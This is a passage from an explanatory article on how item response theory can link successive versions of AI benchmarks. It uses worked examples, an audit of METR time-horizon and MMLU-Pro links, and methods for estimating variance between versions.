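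Habba and colleagues simulated the growth with finished datasets, so their anchors had no time to leak. In practice, a fixed set of anchors can leak like any other static benchmark. Suppose the autumn models would on average get 60% of the anchors right, but have memorised a quarter of them and so get 70%. Their log-odds rise from 0.41 to 0.85, so the link overstates their ability by 0.44 and raises every autumn score by that amount on the log-odds scale. A model whose converted score should be 75% gets about 82%, even if its own training data contained no anchors.

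Exam boards look for faulty anchors by checking whether any have become easier or harder relative to the rest. This works when only a few anchors have leaked, but it can't detect a leak that affects all of them equally, because none then stands out. Benchmark builders can reduce the risk by keeping the anchors private and replacing some of them in each version.

Shared items can change in difficulty for reasons other than leaks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same questions in different languages. With the Rasch model, the rank correlation between item difficulties in two languages averaged about 0.5, both for MMLU and for a multilingual test of school mathematics. Translated items are therefore poor anchors for linking a Swahili test to an English one.

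Finally, the difficulty of the anchors must be close to the ability of the models they link. If a model gets every anchor right, its ability is above the range the anchors can measure, so they can't show how much better it is. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) handles this by generating new items near the model's level and adding them to the existing scale.

### A link through three models

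When two versions share no items, the same models can link them. In this invented example, three older models take both versions:

| Model | Old version | New version | Old, log-odds | New, log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.61 |
| B | 70% | 56% | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| C | 80% | 69% | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A, B and C score 15, 14 and 11 percentage points lower on the new version. On the log-odds scale, all three drop by about 0.60, as the Rasch model would predict if the new questions were all harder by the same amount.

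A new model then scores 75% on the new version. Its log-odds are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Adding 0.60 gives 1.70, so its estimated score on the old version is 1 / (1 + e^−1.70), or about 84.5%. Adding the average drop of 13.3 percentage points instead would give 88.3%, which is too high because gaps shrink near the top of a percentage scale.

The shift is also an estimate. If each version has 500 items, and about half the noise in a score is common to all models (as Wang's rule of thumb implies), the standard error of the shift is about 0.06. That error could move the converted score by about 1.4 points either way, in addition to the noise in the new model's own result.

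The same figures show why relative scores are weaker. With C as the reference, A's relative score is 60/80, or 75%, on the old version and 45/69, or 65%, on the new one. A appears to have lost 10 points relative to C, although no model has changed.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links through a much larger set of common models. It splits benchmarks into subsets of items, fits each subset separately, and uses the same 3,500 to 4,700 models in every subset to put the items on one scale. Most leaderboards have far fewer models.

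### When the new version tests something else

The link above depends on both versions testing the same ability. Suppose three quarters of the new version's questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, but the other quarter require reading long documents, which the old version did not test.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Long documents | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 14% | 56% |
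| C | 80% | 36% | 69% |
| New model | 70% | 90% | 75% |

A, B and C have the same totals as before, so the link still adds 0.60 and gives the new model 84.5% on the old version, where it would really score 70%. The new model's advantage is in long documents, but the link counts it as general ability. Adding items or runs wouldn't reveal the error, because all three linking models happen to be worse at long documents than at ordinary questions, by amounts that look like a uniform rise in difficulty.

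A fourth linking model that was good at long documents but average otherwise would have exposed the problem, so the linking models should have different strengths. Builders can also link each type of question separately. For agent tests, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that maintainers run the same models on both versions, on paired tasks where possible. If the scores shift by similar amounts and the ranking holds, maintainers can present the versions as one linked series. Otherwise they should keep the results apart.

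### The August 2026 audit

Real links often rest on very few models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public evidence of AI progress up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 selected AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. The audit tests two links by fitting a line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

Here g converts scores to a scale such as log-odds. If β is 1, the new version only shifts the scores. Otherwise, it also stretches or squeezes the gaps between models. In the example with A, B and C, β is 1.02.

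The first link joins versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task (by how long people need) at which the model succeeds half the time. Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Minutes of human work might seem to need no linking, but tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for a model. METR gives both estimates for these seven models:

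| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

For seven systems, Costa found a β of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it would be about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. Stretching the scale also makes progress look faster. Since 2023, the leading models' horizons had doubled every 165 days on version 1.0. A β of 1.21 would shorten that doubling time to 137 days, and METR found 131 days on version 1.1.

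This stretch depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. The seven models in the table give a β of about 1.26, so Costa's figures must differ slightly from the table's. Without the GPT-4 models, β is 1.03, with a margin of roughly 0.4 either way because only five models remain. When Costa left out one system at a time, β stayed between 1.13 and 1.28. But every run still included at least one version of GPT-4, so this check can't show how much the result depends on the pair.

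METR had also changed the software that runs its tests, which alone could have affected the scores. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. But on the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with either, and METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to noise. It thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The term b in the sum for a score changed from one version to the next.

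Costa's second link joins MMLU to MMLU-Pro, a harder test with different questions and answer options, through six common systems. The size of β depends on the scale:

| Scale | β |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Probit (based on the normal curve) | 1.04 |
| Raw percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

MMLU-Pro seems to widen the gaps between scores by 31% in raw percentages, but in log-odds it only shifts the scores. Log-odds make more sense for scores that can't exceed 100%. However, a β near 1 doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability, as the example with long documents shows.

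Both links are also imprecise. Costa calculates that they could reliably detect a difference between β and 1 only if it were at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 common systems with the same spread of scores. Doubling the spread would improve the precision of β about as much as quadrupling the number of systems.

Costa therefore argues that maintainers should plan anchors in advance, choosing shared systems or items that span the old range of scores and several model families. The audit also recommends repeatedly testing a "sentinel panel" of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No company can withdraw these models, which solves the problem that limited METR to 14 models. None of the 35 open-weight systems in the audit had a METR time horizon. The panel would still need new members as models improve, because a link based only on weak models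 is unreliable for strong ones.

### Converting scores between benchmarks

The same idea can link entirely different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were one large item:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To fix the scale, they set D to 0 and α to 1 for the WinoGrande benchmark.

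GPT-5 was estimated to have a capability of 2.65, and GPT-4o 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with an α of 2 and a difficulty of 2, the formula predicts scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o. If the difficulty were 3, it would predict 33% and 8%. The gap in scores shrinks from 40 points to 25 even though the difference in capability is the same.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have scored well on them yet. The method is more useful for tracking progress over years than for choosing between two current models.

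Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, apply a similar method to scores that developers report themselves. Their collection covers 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, but has only 10.3% of the possible scores. To test whether using more benchmarks helps, they predicted how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit. The average rank correlation was 0.804 with a selected set of ten benchmarks and 0.839 with the full collection. Much of this accuracy doesn't depend on their method. Averaging standardised scores from the full collection gave 0.827, and another simple statistical model gave 0.849.

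A large collection of benchmarks can count the same evidence several times, so Lin and Lin give less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. With these weights, adding four copies of a benchmark moved models an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. The method could do worse than equal weights when models had scores on different benchmarks, so Lin and Lin also tried calculating the weights separately for each model. Weighting cannot recover bad results that developers chose not to publish.

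Scores from outside sources can also lack comparability with each other, which is the problem linking is meant to solve. When Vařejková and colleagues adjusted exam results using students' scores on another test, the adjustment could be biased if the students had taken different versions of that test. Converting those scores to make them comparable first reduced the bias. Ho and colleagues collected many of their results from outside sources that used different software for different models, so these results may need a similar correction.

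### A question bank that changes every quarter

The Duolingo English Test, a language exam for people, shows how far linking can go with enough data. Its questions change constantly, and computers generate many of them. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe a way to keep its scores comparable without refitting all past results at each update:

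- They fit an IRT model to each quarter's results separately.
- They compare the items that appear in more than one quarter, and drop those whose difficulty has changed the most.
- They use the remaining items to find the shift and multiplier that put each quarter on one scale.
- They repeat this for 200 plausible sets of item values, so that uncertainty about the link carries over into the final estimates.
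- They combine the quarters, with a correction to avoid counting the same starting assumptions several times.

On four quarters of data, the method's estimates of item difficulty correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data. The method understated the uncertainty by 2% to 9%. The researchers all work for Duolingo, but the comparison is demanding because the single fit is the result the method is meant to reproduce.

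Each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, whereas an AI leaderboard may have 50. The method also assumes that each quarter has different test-takers. A panel of models that takes every version would break this assumption, so the method could count much the same evidence more than once. An AI leaderboard could still drop suspicious anchors and report uncertainty about the link.

### Variation between versions

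Even if a program generates every version by the same rules, some versions will be harder than others by chance. A score can vary for three reasons: a version may be harder for every model (variance V), a version may suit one model better than another (I), and the same model may answer differently on another run (R). A test that each model takes only once can't separate these three sources of variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests that a language model marks, and uses three runs for this reason.

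To estimate V, I and R, a builder can generate several versions and run each model several times on each. Suppose a model takes each of five versions four times. Its scores on the same version have a variance of 4, so R is 4. Its average scores on the five versions have a variance of 5. Because each average covers four runs, run-to-run noise contributes R/4 = 1 of this, which leaves 4 for V and I together. Separating V from I requires several models, because V is the part that moves all their scores together. Five versions give only a rough estimate, so a careful builder would generate more.

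If V is 3 and I is 1, the standard error of the difference between two models is:

| | One run per model | Four runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the same version | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Each takes a different version | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |

Giving both models the same version removes V. If each model took four shared versions once each, the standard error would be 1.6 points, using as many runs as one version taken four times. Rerunning a single version soon stops helping. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between items accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model. Even unlimited reruns would therefore reduce the standard error by only 3% to 23%.

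SSP-Bench's stability score compares only the rankings from different runs. *DERELAB* (2026), a generated test of reasoning about rules with exceptions, measures how stable the scores themselves are. Eight models took 20 versions of the test, and the intraclass correlation was 0.949. This is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models rather than the choice of version, so it depends on how different the models are. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.949 would mean that a score typically varied by about 3.5 points between versions. If the standard deviation were only 3 points, the same variation between versions would give a correlation of 0.43. A high correlation across models of all sizes is therefore weak evidence that a test can separate the best two.

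Renewing the marking rules can add even more variation than renewing the questions. In LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that use software tools, a language model writes new marking criteria for the 95 tasks on every run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same setup, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task independently had a 69.4% chance of success (the average score), the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. The agents' behaviour also varied between runs, so the new criteria may not be the main cause of the variation. Marking one fixed set of answers repeatedly, with old and new criteria, would show how much the criteria contribute.

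Averaging scores over versions removes only chance differences. Messing notes that the effects of fixed choices, such as the scoring method, remain. If a new version also has a new judge or a new source of questions, its maintainers should report the results with and without that change.

### Frozen versions beside a renewed set

A practical compromise is to publish numbered versions of a benchmark that never change and to run a renewed set of questions beside them. The frozen versions let anyone repeat an old result, while the renewed set shows how models do on questions they haven't seen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* follows part of this arrangement by keeping versions 1.0 and 1.1 available and marking which is current. Humanity's Last Exam has both a finalised set of 2,500 questions and a rolling version.

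The version number has to cover more than the questions. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models, although no task had changed. A correction to the answer key, a new judge or a different limit on steps can have a similar effect. Each of these changes should get a new version number, and the maintainers should keep the old scores rather than overwrite them with converted ones.

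At each update, the maintainers can run a fixed panel of models on the old and new versions and publish the link with its margin of error. They should also occasionally link a new version directly to an early one. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.06 on the log-odds scale, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.12, and a chain of nine has 0.18. A direct link avoids this build-up of error, as long as the early version is not too easy for the current models.

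Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can also reveal exposure to the old questions. In the first linking example, a model that scored 75% on the new version should score about 84.5% on the old one. If it scored 92%, the extra 7.5 points would be a reason to look for memorised questions, or for an ability that the old version tests and the new one doesn't.
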